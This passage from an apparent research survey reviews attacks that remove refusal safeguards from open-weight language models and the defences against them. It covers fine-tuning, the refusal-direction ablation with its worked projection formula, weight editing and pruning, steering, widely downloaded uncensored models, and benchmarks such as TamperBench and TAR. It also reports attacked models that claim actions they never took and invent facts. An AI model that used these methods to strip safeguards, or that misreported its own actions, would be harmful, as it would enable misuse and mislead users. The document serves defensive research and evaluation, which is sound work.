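The Llama results show the same limit. Fine-tuning made the 1B model refuse far less often but left its biology accuracy at 57%. To reach 85%, an attacker would be much better off downloading the 405B model, which Meta had already paid to train.

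When no available model has the skill an attacker needs, the attacker has to train a model to have it. A missing fact may be easy to supply by pasting a document into the prompt, but training a skill takes many good examples or many scored attempts, and somebody has to know which ones are right. Hacking is one of the easier skills to train because a computer can check whether an exploit works. Checking a laboratory procedure may require a laboratory and someone competent to work in it, and an attacker who has both may not need much help from the model. OpenAI tried to add dangerous skills to gpt-oss before releasing it, using expertise and computing power that few attackers have.

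The most an attacker would need to spend is the cost of training a capable model from scratch, which is many millions of dollars at the frontier. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) uses this limit to define a realistic aim for defenders, which is to make recovering a dangerous ability as expensive as possible without ruining related useful skills. No change to the weights can make recovery impossible, since an attacker with enough computing power could always train a new model.

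In principle, a developer could make an attack that costs a few dollars far more expensive by keeping the dangerous knowledge out of the training data, as *Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes, or by deleting it from the finished model. Deletion would be more convenient, because the developer could wait until a test revealed a dangerous ability and then remove only that. *Selective Capability Removal* tested several deletion methods on public open-weight models, using harmless stand-ins for dangerous abilities, such as recalling facts and running code. No method met all three requirements, which were to work on a finished model, withstand both harmful fine-tuning and weight editing, and leave other skills intact.

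## Suppressing refusal by editing and steering

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training on examples. Someone who has the weights and knows what inside the model produces refusals can also calculate a change directly. Weight editing changes the stored weights, while activation steering changes the model's internal activity as it runs. Both methods build on a 2024 discovery about how chat models refuse.

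### The refusal direction

While a model processes a request, it keeps a list of numbers for each token. These lists are the model's activity, and in a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters each list typically has about 4,000 numbers. Every layer adjusts these numbers, and their final values determine the next token. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of possible lists. The further the activity extends in a concept's direction, the more that concept affects what the model writes.

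Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal in 13 open-weight chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful requests and 128 harmless ones, averaged the model's internal activity for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. The resulting direction depended on where in the model they measured the activity, so they used another 64 requests to choose the one that worked best.

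They then removed the direction from the models' activity, and models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests largely stopped refusing. When they added the direction instead, the models refused harmless requests. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". Together, these results show that the direction helps cause refusals and is not just a by-product of them.

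Arditi and colleagues note that the direction could represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself. They also found that a string of nonsense text that made a small Qwen model comply with harmful requests reduced its activity along this direction to about the level of a harmless request. They tested only one string on one model, but the result suggests that some jailbreak prompts defeat the same mechanism as the edits.

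### Removing a direction from two numbers

Suppose a model's activity consisted of two numbers instead of thousands. The average is (2, 1) for harmless requests and (5, 5) for harmful ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, since 3² + 4² = 5². Dividing by that length gives a refusal direction with a length of 1:

*r* = (0.6, 0.8)

To find how far any activity *x* extends along *r*, multiply the matching numbers and add the results. The harmful average extends 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, and the harmless average extends 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Removing the direction means subtracting exactly that much of it:

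*x*′ = *x* − (*r* · *x*) *r*

| | Activity | Amount along *r* | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average harmful request | (5, 5) | 7 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Average harmless request | (2, 1) | 2 | (0.8, −0.6) |

The two averages are now identical, so the later layers cannot distinguish them. Individual requests vary around these averages, so they would still differ from one another, but not along *r*.

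The opposite operation, adding (3, 4) to the harmless average, gives (5, 5). The model then treats a harmless request as harmful, as in the yoga refusal.

Removing one direction from a vector of 4,000 numbers leaves the other 3,999 directions untouched, which is why a model can lose its refusals and keep most of its other abilities.

### Changing the run or changing the file

In steering, the software performs this subtraction for every token and at every layer while the model runs. Editing gets the same result by changing the weights once. Everything in the activity comes from matrices that write into it, so the attacker replaces each such matrix *W* with

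*W*′ = *W* − *r* *r*ᵀ*W*

*r*ᵀ*W* measures how much the matrix writes along *r*, and the formula subtracts that part. If no matrix writes along *r*, the activity never has a component along *r*. Arditi and colleagues prove that the two methods are equivalent when the steering covers the whole model, so the success rates they measured for one also hold for the other.

Both methods therefore need the same knowledge and the same few hundred requests, but they differ in convenience. An edited model is an ordinary file that runs at normal speed in standard software, and its maker can give it to people who don't know what a refusal direction is. Steering needs software that can change the model's activations as it runs, and the attacker has to load that software for every session. But the attacker can turn steering off, or use it only for requests that the original model refuses.

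Arditi and colleagues estimate that editing a 70B model takes less than $5 of computing. Fine-tuning is at least as cheap, since Volkov removed the refusals from Llama 3 70B for under $2.50 in the same year. But editing requires only harmful requests, not harmful answers, and the attacker doesn't have to set up a training run. The saving in data is fairly small, because later fine-tuning attacks worked with 51 examples or fewer.

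The researchers measured the edit's success on 159 requests from HarmBench, the test that Volkov also used. They ran the edited models with and without the developer's recommended system prompt.

| Model | Original model | Edited, with the default system prompt | Edited, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
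| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The safety instructions in Llama 2's default system prompt still worked surprisingly well after the edit. That doesn't help the developer much, because anyone with a private copy of the model can delete the system prompt, so the last column is a better guide to what an attacker gets.

### Editing models that resist fine-tuning

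In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested whether protections against harmful fine-tuning also stop an attacker who does no training. They applied two such protections, SEAM and TAR, to Llama-3.1-8B. SEAM links harmful and harmless abilities, so that training the model to give harmful answers makes it worse at everything else. TAR trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks.

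The main test used harmful requests from BeaverTails, a public collection, and another AI model judged the answers. For comparison, the researchers tried a prefill that began every answer with the same generic opening.

| Protection | No attack | Fixed prefill | Editing | Editing and prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond ordinary refusal training | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
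| TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |

SEAM barely hindered the edit. Like the "self-destructive" safeguard in *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, it takes effect only when somebody trains the model.

However, the editing figures combine results from 96 edited models. Kuo and colleagues varied where the edit changed the model and how strongly, and they counted a request as answered if at least one of the 96 models answered it. They also measured how many requests were answered when they used fewer of these models, chosen either at random or by how well they had worked on a separate set of requests.

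| Edited versions tried | SEAM, chosen at random | SEAM, chosen by testing | TAR, chosen at random | TAR, chosen by testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 58% | 5% | 6% |
| 5 | 16% | 69% | 12% | 14% |
| 10 | 26% | 70% | 15% | 15% |
| 20 | 39% | 72% | 19% | 21% |
| All 96 | 73% | 73% | 26% | 26% |

A single random edit is almost useless against either protection. Against SEAM, an attacker who tests edited versions and picks the best can get a single file that answers 58% of requests, which is good enough to keep and share. Against TAR, the version chosen this way answers only 6%, compared with 5% for the model before any attack. To reach 26% against TAR, the attacker would have to send each request to many edited models and recognise which answer was good. That is feasible on a private machine, but it doesn't produce one file that other people can download and use.

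The comparison with prefill also favors editing because editing had 96 attempts at each request, while prefill had one, with a weak, generic opening. Struppek and colleagues found that the best kind of prefill worked nearly four times as often as a generic one. The 65-point gap between editing and prefill on the unprotected Llama is therefore weak evidence of how they would compare if the attacker put equal effort into both. The two attacks can also reinforce each other. On a 3B Llama with SEAM, editing alone succeeded on 41% of requests, and editing followed by the prefill succeeded on 80%.

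TAR's resistance looks weaker outside this one test. On a TAR version of Gemma with 1 billion parameters, editing succeeded on 76% of BeaverTails requests. Kuo and colleagues also later tested TAR on Llama-3.1-8B with a different AI judge, and editing succeeded 83% of the time. The jump from 26% to 83% suggests that the measured success rate depends heavily on what the judge classifies as harmful.

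TAR also made the model it protected less capable. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was 68.0% for the ordinary Llama, 63.0% with SEAM and 47.4% with TAR. Few developers would accept a 20-point loss, and some attackers would not want the model even with its refusals removed.

Kuo and colleagues propose a defence that trains the model to stay safe after a simulated edit. On the small Gemma model, it cut the edit's success rate from 93% to 49%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 0% to 11%. On Llama-3.1-8B, it cut editing's success rate from 99% to 65% and did nothing against fine-tuning. Combining it with TAR gave some protection against both, with success rates of 67% for editing and 43% for fine-tuning, so an attacker who chose editing would still get most of the requests answered.

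### What editing costs in ability

An edit removes a direction that the model may also use for other purposes, so it can reduce the model's abilities. Arditi and colleagues found little sign of this in the largest model from each of five families. Scores on two knowledge exams and a mathematics test changed by 1.5 points or less. But scores on a truthfulness test fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in all five models. That test covers misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the subjects models refuse to discuss.

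*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) compared four publicly available editing tools on 16 models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. "Abliteration" is the hobbyists' name for this kind of edit. One tool worked on all 16 models, and the others each worked on between five and 11. Young had scores from before and after editing for only three models and three of the tools. Two of the three calculate the edit in a single pass. The third tries 50 versions and keeps the one that best balances removing refusals against preserving the model's other behaviour. The table gives accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems, where the differences were largest.

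| Model | Original | Single pass, tool A | Single pass, tool B | Automated search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 44.6% | 43.6% | 44.4% | 40.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.5% | 47.6% | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 70.9% | 72.4% | 70.5% | 52.1% |

The changes range from a gain of 1.51 points, which is small enough to be chance, to a loss of 18.81, which is not. The loss may have occurred because the automated search optimised for a poor measure of side effects. It compared the first token of replies to harmless requests, which reveals little about whether a model can still do a calculation of several steps. Young suggests instead that refusal and mathematical reasoning may depend on some of the same parts of the model. This is less likely, because the single-pass edits should then have harmed Yi's mathematics too, and they did not.

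The search took about 45 minutes per model, and the fastest single-pass tool took about two minutes. At $3 an hour for a data-centre chip, the search cost about $2.25 and the single-pass tool about 10 cents. The single-pass tools also did less damage, but Young reports refusal rates only for the search, so the single-pass tools may have left more refusals in place.

After the search, the eight models for which Young gives results still refused between 2 and 54 of 100 harmful requests. These counts rely on a list of typical refusal phrases, which made the attack look weaker than it was because edited models often begin with a warning and then answer anyway. In a check of 900 answers, the list classed 72.2% as compliant, while a trained classifier classed 95.7% as compliant. Souly and colleagues found the opposite error with prompt jailbreaks.

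### How few weights carry refusal

An attacker can also suppress refusals by deleting weights. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) scored every weight in Llama 2's 7B and 13B chat models for its importance to refusals and, separately, to ordinary tasks. They deleted weights that mattered for refusals but little for ordinary tasks. After they deleted less than 3% of the weights, the share of harmful requests the model answered rose from zero to over 90%.

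Separating the two kinds of weights was essential. When the researchers simply deleted the weights that mattered most for refusals, the 7B model's average accuracy on six ordinary tests fell from 58% to about 35%, no better than the roughly 37% expected from random guessing. Deleting only the weights specific to refusal kept accuracy above 50%. Wei and colleagues call the effect on ability mild, although a fall to 50% would erase more than a third of the model's advantage over guessing.

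Removing patterns that span many weights, as a low-rank adapter does, weakened refusals with less loss of accuracy. Removing about 2.5% of the patterns in each matrix was enough to weaken refusals severely. One modified model kept the full 58% accuracy and answered 71% of plainly worded harmful requests.

Freezing the weights most important for safety did little to protect a model from fine-tuning in a test by Wei and colleagues. They fine-tuned the model on 50 harmless examples with different shares of its weights frozen. It then answered 91% of harmful requests with no weights frozen, 91% with 48% frozen, and 85% with 67% frozen. Fine-tuning can apparently bypass refusal by changing other weights. An attacker with a private copy of the model can also unfreeze the weights.

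### Steering and its limits

The equivalence that Arditi and colleagues proved applies to steering that removes the direction everywhere in the model. In practice, people often steer at only one point, so the effects of that method need separate evidence. In *Ablating Safety*, Isaac and Gervais (2026) tested whether suppressing refusals this way would make small open models more useful for legitimate cybersecurity tasks, such as repairing insecure code, and whether it would also make them help with misuse.

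In three Qwen models with up to 3 billion parameters, steering raised the average score on the legitimate tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50 out of 1. Compliance with requests for misuse rose from 0.10 to 0.47, or from 3 to 14 of 30 answers. The exact rates are uncertain because each model received only ten such requests. Fine-tuning the same models on examples of the legitimate work raised the task score to 0.87, with unsafe compliance at 0.13. Steering made the models much more willing to help but hardly more competent, as expected from an attack that only removes refusals.

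The outcome also depended on what the researchers removed. Removing four directions together instead of one resulted in a task score of 0.51 but left unsafe compliance at its original rate of 0.10. Isaac and Gervais warn that the effect of steering depends on the layer, the kind of prompt and the way the software runs the model. An attacker may therefore have to experiment before steering works, and repeat that work for each new model.

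Isaac and Gervais see a use for steering in laboratories, because it lets a developer check what a model would do without refusals and avoid creating an unsafe file that could leak. Anthropic could do something similar in its tests of Claude Opus 4.6 because it runs the model. Customers who use a closed API, or who rent an open-weight model from an ordinary hosting service, can only send and receive text, so they cannot alter the model's activations. Steering requires control of the running model, and an outsider with that control almost always has the weights too and could edit them permanently instead.

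### Refusal is not always one direction

Later work found more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals because a request is unsafe, is too vague, or needs an ability the model lacks. Each kind has its own direction, though the safety-related ones are closer to one another than to the rest. Steering along any of them has much the same effect, making the model refuse more or less in general. But removing one direction leaves other components of refusal in place.

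*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two related earlier findings. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. A jailbroken model may therefore still represent a request as harmful while answering it.

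This means an attacker may not be able to remove every refusal with one edit. The obstacle is modest, because the attacker can also remove several directions, add a prefill or fine-tune the model. Developers may be able to use this to make editing less effective, though. Young cites work in which a model learned to give longer, more explanatory refusals, which spread the refusal signal over many tokens. The success rate of editing fell from 70–80% to under 10%. That result covers only editing, so an attacker could still use fine-tuning.

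### Thousands of ready-made models

Most people who want a model without refusals can download one instead of editing a model themselves. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in the Transformer article *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, hosted more than 6,500 such models in July 2026. The count relies on tags chosen by uploaders, so it includes models whose makers removed refusals by fine-tuning as well as by editing, and possibly some that still refuse many requests.

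*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) searched more broadly and found 8,608 repositories on the same site by September 2025, with 43.1 million downloads. Its search terms included "roleplay" and "unlock", so the lower figure for 2026 does not mean the number has fallen. The downloads overstate the number of users, because one person may download the same model many times. One popular Qwen model had 38.4 million downloads at the time, so these altered models were a small part of the site's traffic.

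The study also tested whether the models behaved as labeled. Twenty altered models complied fully or partly with an average of 80.0% of 50 unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for five unaltered models. Larger models were not consistently more compliant than smaller ones. More than half of the repositories used a file format designed for consumer hardware, and the most common model size was about 8 billion parameters. A person with a good home computer can therefore run a typical altered model.

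Twenty accounts provide 86% of the downloads. A website that wanted to restrict these models could start with those accounts, although others could upload the same files again. Hugging Face's rules prohibit models designed to gain unauthorised access to systems or produce malicious code. In early October it removed an edited version of Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3. The maker of the edited version had advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the same maker still offered another edited GLM-5.3, which refused only 7.5% of harmful requests in the maker's own tests. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed the first version and left others.

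GLM-5.3 matters more than most of the models in these counts because it is good at hacking. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic report, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that it could build complete exploits on its own. Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. According to Stokel-Walker, it produced a working exploit for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts and, in a separate test, complied with every harmful request after the researchers removed its safety restrictions. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, but CAISI's separate assessment also rated the model highly for hacking. Two months earlier, Kimi K3 had completed none of the exploits in its government test, so removing refusals from an open-weight model now gives an attacker considerably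 more hacking capability than it did in July.

An edited version of GLM-5.3 went on sale within about a month of the original's release. The Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒 (2026) reported that a start-up had removed the model's refusals by editing its weights and was marketing the result for offensive security work. The company says the edited model keeps its reasoning and coding abilities and still refuses to write about self-harm or the sexual abuse of children. In October 2025, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found only one uncensored model among 529 on a large service that sells access to hosted models.

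| Route to a model without refusals | What the user needs | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Find the direction and edit the model | A few hundred requests and hardware to run the model | Programming and some knowledge of how models work inside |
| Use somebody else's editing tool | Suitable hardware and, for a small model, 2 to 45 minutes | Following technical instructions |
| Download an edited model | Hardware to run it | The same as for any open-weight model |
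| Rent an edited model | An account and the fee | The same as for any chatbot |

The discovery took seven researchers with experience of studying models' internal activity. Others could then reuse their method, and most users now rely on models that someone else has already edited. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that there is a gap between this and distributing the models to everyone. Distribution also reaches people who could not have edited a model themselves or would not have bothered.

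Some skill still helps in choosing a model. Users can't tell from the maker's label how much ability the edit destroyed. Someone who downloaded Young's worst version of Yi, for example, would have a model that refuses less but gets many more arithmetic problems wrong. A user who can test models would notice this and pick another, but a novice might not.

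## Attacks and defences tested on the same open models

The success rates for fine-tuning, weight editing and steering come from different models, test questions and judges, so they don't reliably show which attack on downloaded weights works best. A few studies have run several attacks on the same models under the same rules. Some have also tested defences meant to make such attacks require more resources.

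### TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues designed TamperBench to compare attacks and defences on the same open models. They tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with up to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of one Llama model, each specially trained to resist attacks.

Six of the nine attacks fine-tune the model on harmful examples. Three of these are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which Murphy and colleagues had used on vendors' services. TamperBench runs them on harmful examples alone because there is no screening to evade. Two other attacks fine-tune the model on harmless examples, to measure the damage an honest user could do by accident. The last is an embedding attack, which alters the model's internal representation of the request while the model runs, without changing its weights.

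Fine-tuning is sensitive to its settings, so one failed run may reflect poor settings rather than a robust model. An automated search therefore tried 40 combinations of settings for each pair of model and attack. Each pair's score is the highest StrongREJECT score among runs that stayed within the benchmark's limit on lost ability, which is a drop of a tenth from the model's original MMLU-Pro score.

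| Attack with harmful data | Mean score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning that sets instruction-following against refusal | 0.84 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 0.82 |
| Fine-tuning an adapter | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning with a hidden trigger | 0.79 |
| Multilingual fine-tuning | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning with a writing-style instruction | 0.76 |

Every model scored above 0.74 under its worst attack. The strongest form of jailbreak-tuning scored highest on 14 of the 21 models, but its average lead over ordinary fine-tuning was only 0.02 to 0.03, so an attacker with a private copy gains little by using it. Training an adapter instead of all the weights lowered the score by only about 0.01 and needs far less memory. The embedding attack was milder on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Even training on the harmless data made models more harmful.

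Each score is the best of 40 trials, so it reflects what an attacker can achieve with repeated attempts rather than on the first. At Volkov's price of under 50 cents a run for Llama 3 8B, a small model, 40 trials would cost less than $20, plus the cost of grading the answers. At the $1,080 per attempt estimated earlier for Kimi K3, 40 trials would cost about $43,000.

The developer's own safety training made no consistent difference. Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 across the harmful attacks, compared with 0.84 for its base version, which had no such training. In the Llama 3 family, the trained versions usually ended up slightly more harmful than the base versions. They refused about as often after the attacks but gave better answers.

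The two larger models tested were no more resistant either. Hossain and colleagues ran a smaller test on them, using adapters, 64 harmful examples and 30 trials. Llama-3-70B reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version, and Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81.

None of the benchmark's nine attacks edits out a refusal direction, supplies a prefill or uses reinforcement learning, though all three methods matter for a ranking. The defences it covers all aim to preserve refusals, so it does not test models that lack the dangerous knowledge. It also does not check whether harmful answers are correct. Its limit on lost ability relies on a sample of 560 exam questions. When an attack cut that score by a tenth or more, scores for conversation, mathematics, programming and following instructions usually fell by as much. A large drop in the exam score is therefore a good sign of wider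 damage, but a steady score doesn't prove that the other abilities survived.

### Three attacks and the models they produce

*Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) compares harmful fine-tuning with weight editing and reinforcement learning on the same two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

Harmful reinforcement learning trains a model with scores instead of example answers. A second AI model scores each of the first model's answers by how seriously it breaks a safety policy, and training makes the first model more likely to give answers like those that score above average.

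| Attack | Data | Other needs |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful fine-tuning | 64 harmful requests, each with a compliant answer | A training run |
| Harmful reinforcement learning | 64 harmful requests | A training run and a model to score the answers |
| Weight editing | Harmful and harmless requests, without answers | A calculation on the model's internal activity |

Reinforcement learning needs less data but more computing power, because the model must generate many answers and the scoring model must score them. Very few requests may be enough. Kabir and Tiganj also trained models on only eight requests from a single category, such as deception or privacy. With the partial exception of the privacy model, these models became harmful across 16 categories, with an average score of about 4.6 out of 5.

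All three attacks brought both models close to the maximum harmfulness score on direct requests, but other tests showed large differences. In the table, a "valid harmful answer" is one that complied and passed a check on its content. "Accepts a false premise" means the model supplied information about something that doesn't exist.

| | Original | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
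| Qwen: school mathematics | 83.8% | 74.6% | 83.7% | 84.7% |
| Qwen: programming | 85.4% | 71.3% | 84.1% | 84.8% |
| Qwen: valid harmful answers | 19.8% | 54.0% | 56.2% | 53.8% |
| Qwen: accepts a false premise | 60.8% | 96.8% | 98.8% | 75.5% |
| Llama: school mathematics | 76.9% | 2.4% | 77.5% | 77.0% |
| Llama: programming | 68.3% | 0.0% | 68.9% | 66.5% |
| Llama: valid harmful answers | 21.8% | 30.9% | 66.4% | 60.0% |
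| Llama: accepts a false premise | 16.0% | 98.3% | 97.0% | 12.5% |

The fine-tuned Llama could no longer do arithmetic or write working programs, and it gave about half as many valid harmful answers as the other two altered versions. This shows the risk of careless fine-tuning but doesn't establish how much ability a model must lose when it is fine-tuned. Kabir and Tiganj kept training until compliance nearly matched the level reached with reinforcement learning, and they acknowledge that the two methods' settings were not fully matched. TamperBench's search found settings that removed refusals from models of this size while keeping at least nine-tenths of the exam score.

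Reinforcement learning preserved ability much better but taught the models to agree to almost everything. They claimed to have completed actions they had no means of carrying out, and they invented facts on request, because the reward favoured compliance and gave no credit for admitting that something was impossible. An attacker who can't check the answers could easily be misled. A short round of further training that rewarded the models for admitting their limits partly fixed this fault, though both models stayed harmful. It cut the rate of accepting false premises from 97.0% to 2.0% for Llama, but only from 98.8% to 78.8% for Qwen.

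The models trained by reinforcement learning still rated harmful requests as policy violations about as strongly as the original models did, but answered them anyway. Adding an instruction to think about safety first lowered Qwen's harmfulness score from 5.0 to 1.0 and Llama's from 5.0 to 2.7. Kabir and Tiganj say that fine-tuning, by contrast, destroys a model's ability to recognise harm and makes it unresponsive to such reminders. Their figures support the contrast only for Qwen, where the fine-tuned version's score fell from 4.8 to 4.1. The fine-tuned Llama's score fell from 4.9 to 2.5, slightly more than that of the version trained by reinforcement learning.

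The attacks also differed in how fully the researchers could undo them. Restoring the original refusal direction largely repaired the edited models, partly repaired those trained by reinforcement learning and did not help the fine-tuned ones. Only a company that hosts models for its customers could use the reminder or the repair.

Kabir and Tiganj tested two fairly small models and did not repeat the training to see how much the results vary. Still, in their comparison, editing did little damage to either model, which gives attackers another reason to prefer it.

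### Predicting prompt attacks from tampering

Developers can test a model only against jailbreaks they know about. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* whether attacks on a model's weights or internal activity could help predict its vulnerability to prompts that nobody has tried yet.

One study tested 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that researchers had trained, using eight methods, to forget hazardous biology. It applied five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering to each version, and measured how much of the lost score on the WMDP biology questions came back.

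Harmful fine-tuning gave a fairly reliable upper limit on what prompt attacks could do. The better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 versions. The UK AI Security Institute then tried its own prompt attack, which it kept secret from the colleagues who had chosen the other attacks. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 of the 65 versions. These counts overstate the evidence, because all the versions came from one model and most were snapshots of the same few training runs.

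Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering could predict which versions were more vulnerable to prompt attacks. Versions that were more vulnerable to milder tampering, such as deleting some weights or fine-tuning on harmless text, also tended to be more vulnerable to prompts. The relationship was weaker for the institute's secret attack. Adding tampering results to a forecast based on other prompt attacks modestly improved its correlation with the worst prompt attack, from 0.77 to 0.83.

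The evidence on refusals is more limited. In a separate test of nine models, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuning again tended to work better than prompts. But Che and colleagues found no clear evidence that success at tampering was correlated with success at prompting, and nine models are too few to settle whether it is.

A developer whose model stayed safe after harmful fine-tuning would therefore have good reason to expect most prompt attacks to fail too. But hardly any useful models pass that test, and a failure is little guide to how much effort a jailbreak takes. A model that an expert can jailbreak in 10 minutes and one that takes seven hours could both stop refusing harmful requests after the same cheap fine-tuning run.

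The forgetting was easy to reverse. The most successful method cut the biology score from 70% to 26% with little loss of general ability, but the best tampering attack brought it back to 66%. Fine-tuning for at most 16 steps on no more than 128 examples recovered over 30 percentage points for every method that left the model useful. Only TAR largely resisted tampering, and it impaired the model's ability to write fluent text.

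### Training against simulated attacks

TAR, which stands for Tampering Attack Resistance, is an attempt to make fine-tuning attacks fail by rehearsing them. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, begin with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training, and then repeat four steps:

1. Make a copy of the model and fine-tune the copy as an attacker would, for 64 steps.
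2. Measure how unsafe the attacked copy has become.
3. Work out which change to the weights would make the attacked copy safer.
4. Apply that change to the original model, along with a correction that preserves its ordinary abilities.

The objective is to find weights that are useful before an attack and still safe after one. Calculating exactly how each original weight affects the result of 64 training steps would take a great deal of computation, so the fourth step relies on the approximation that a change that helps the attacked copy will also help the original.

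The results depend heavily on how the second step defines "unsafe". Rewarding the model for making dangerous text hard to learn disrupted only the first few steps of the simulated attack, and the attacker soon recovered. The researchers got better results when they rewarded the attacked copy for being as uncertain as possible about each next word of the dangerous text.

Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct both to protect its refusals and to keep it from relearning dangerous knowledge. The post-attack figures for refusals are averages over five fine-tuning attacks, and those for knowledge are averages over 24 to 26.

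| | Without TAR | With TAR |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered after attack | 72.5% | 63.9% |
| Conversation score before attack (out of 10) | 8.1 | 6.3 |
| Hazardous biology after attack | 70.5% | 35.2% |
| Other knowledge before attack (biology version) | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Hazardous chemistry after attack | 47.8% | 27.1% |
| Other knowledge before attack (chemistry version) | 68.2% | 56.5% |
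| Hazardous cybersecurity after attack | 46.4% | 28.6% |
| Other knowledge before attack (cybersecurity version) | 68.2% | 60.7% |

TAR improved the protection of refusals by less than nine percentage points and made the model noticeably worse at conversation. The knowledge results look much stronger, since guessing would score 25%. But TAR also lowered the model's other knowledge by about 11 points, and the protection was less dependable when the attacker trained an adapter, which is the fine-tuning method that needs the fewest resources.

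Independent tests were less favourable. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran some of the original attacks on the official TAR model for biology. Changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the training examples, could make an attack succeed where it had failed. An attacker can try other seeds by paying for a few more runs. Small changes to the training software, its settings or the wording of the test could also overturn the original results.

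Qi and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from the makers of safes. One standard rating certifies only that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A developer could likewise state which kinds of attack and how much training a model can withstand. Such a limited assurance is less useful for a model, though, because nobody interrupts an attacker who has a private copy, whereas someone may notice a burglar within 15 minutes.

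TamperBench's results for TAR support the same conclusion. The published version of TAR reduced the worst score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12, but the protected model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the ordinary model. Eight points of that loss came from answers that didn't follow the required format, and the rest came from wrong answers. The benchmark limits how much ability a model can lose in an attack, measured from this low starting point, so even a successful attack on TAR yields a poor model. An attacker would do better to download the ordinary Llama. A defence that reduces ability this much is useful only if no unprotected model of similar ability is available.

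Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences, including TAR, and applied each to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Four defences made little difference on two of the models, where the average harmfulness score after harmful attacks stayed within 0.04 of the unprotected level. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, yet the attacked models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness. Models this damaged are unlikely to give reliable help, so their StrongREJECT scores probably overstate the danger.

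Defences did better against a deliberately weak attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. After the researchers tuned a defence called Booster, the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B under this attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Someone with a private copy of a model would not keep to those limits, but a vendor that sells fine-tuning can limit training and screen out most harmful examples. These defences may therefore be more useful on closed services than in the open models for which many researchers intend them.

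*A Few Steps Further* offers an explanation for the repeated failures. Each of the 15 defences it examines is designed to resist only limited attacks, such as small changes to the weights or short simulated attacks. The developer must choose a defence before release, and an attacker can then train for longer than the developer planned for. The study tested six of the defences, not including TAR, on four models by fine-tuning on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes. All 72 runs on protected models made the model more harmful, raising its StrongREJECT score by an average of 0.37.

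The defences generally failed, but one kept harmfulness low on one model throughout the training, and in several other runs the model became harmful only as it lost general ability. Even a defence that withstood longer training would not be enough by itself, since Kuo and colleagues got past TAR without any training.

### Leaving the knowledge out

The other approach is to keep dangerous material out of a model's original training data, so that removing refusals exposes much less. *Deep Ignorance*, by researchers at the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tests this for biology.

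The filter has two stages. A simple program first searches every document for terms common in texts on hazardous biology. Over 90% of documents contain too few of these terms to need further review. A small AI classifier then reads the rest and decides which to remove. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

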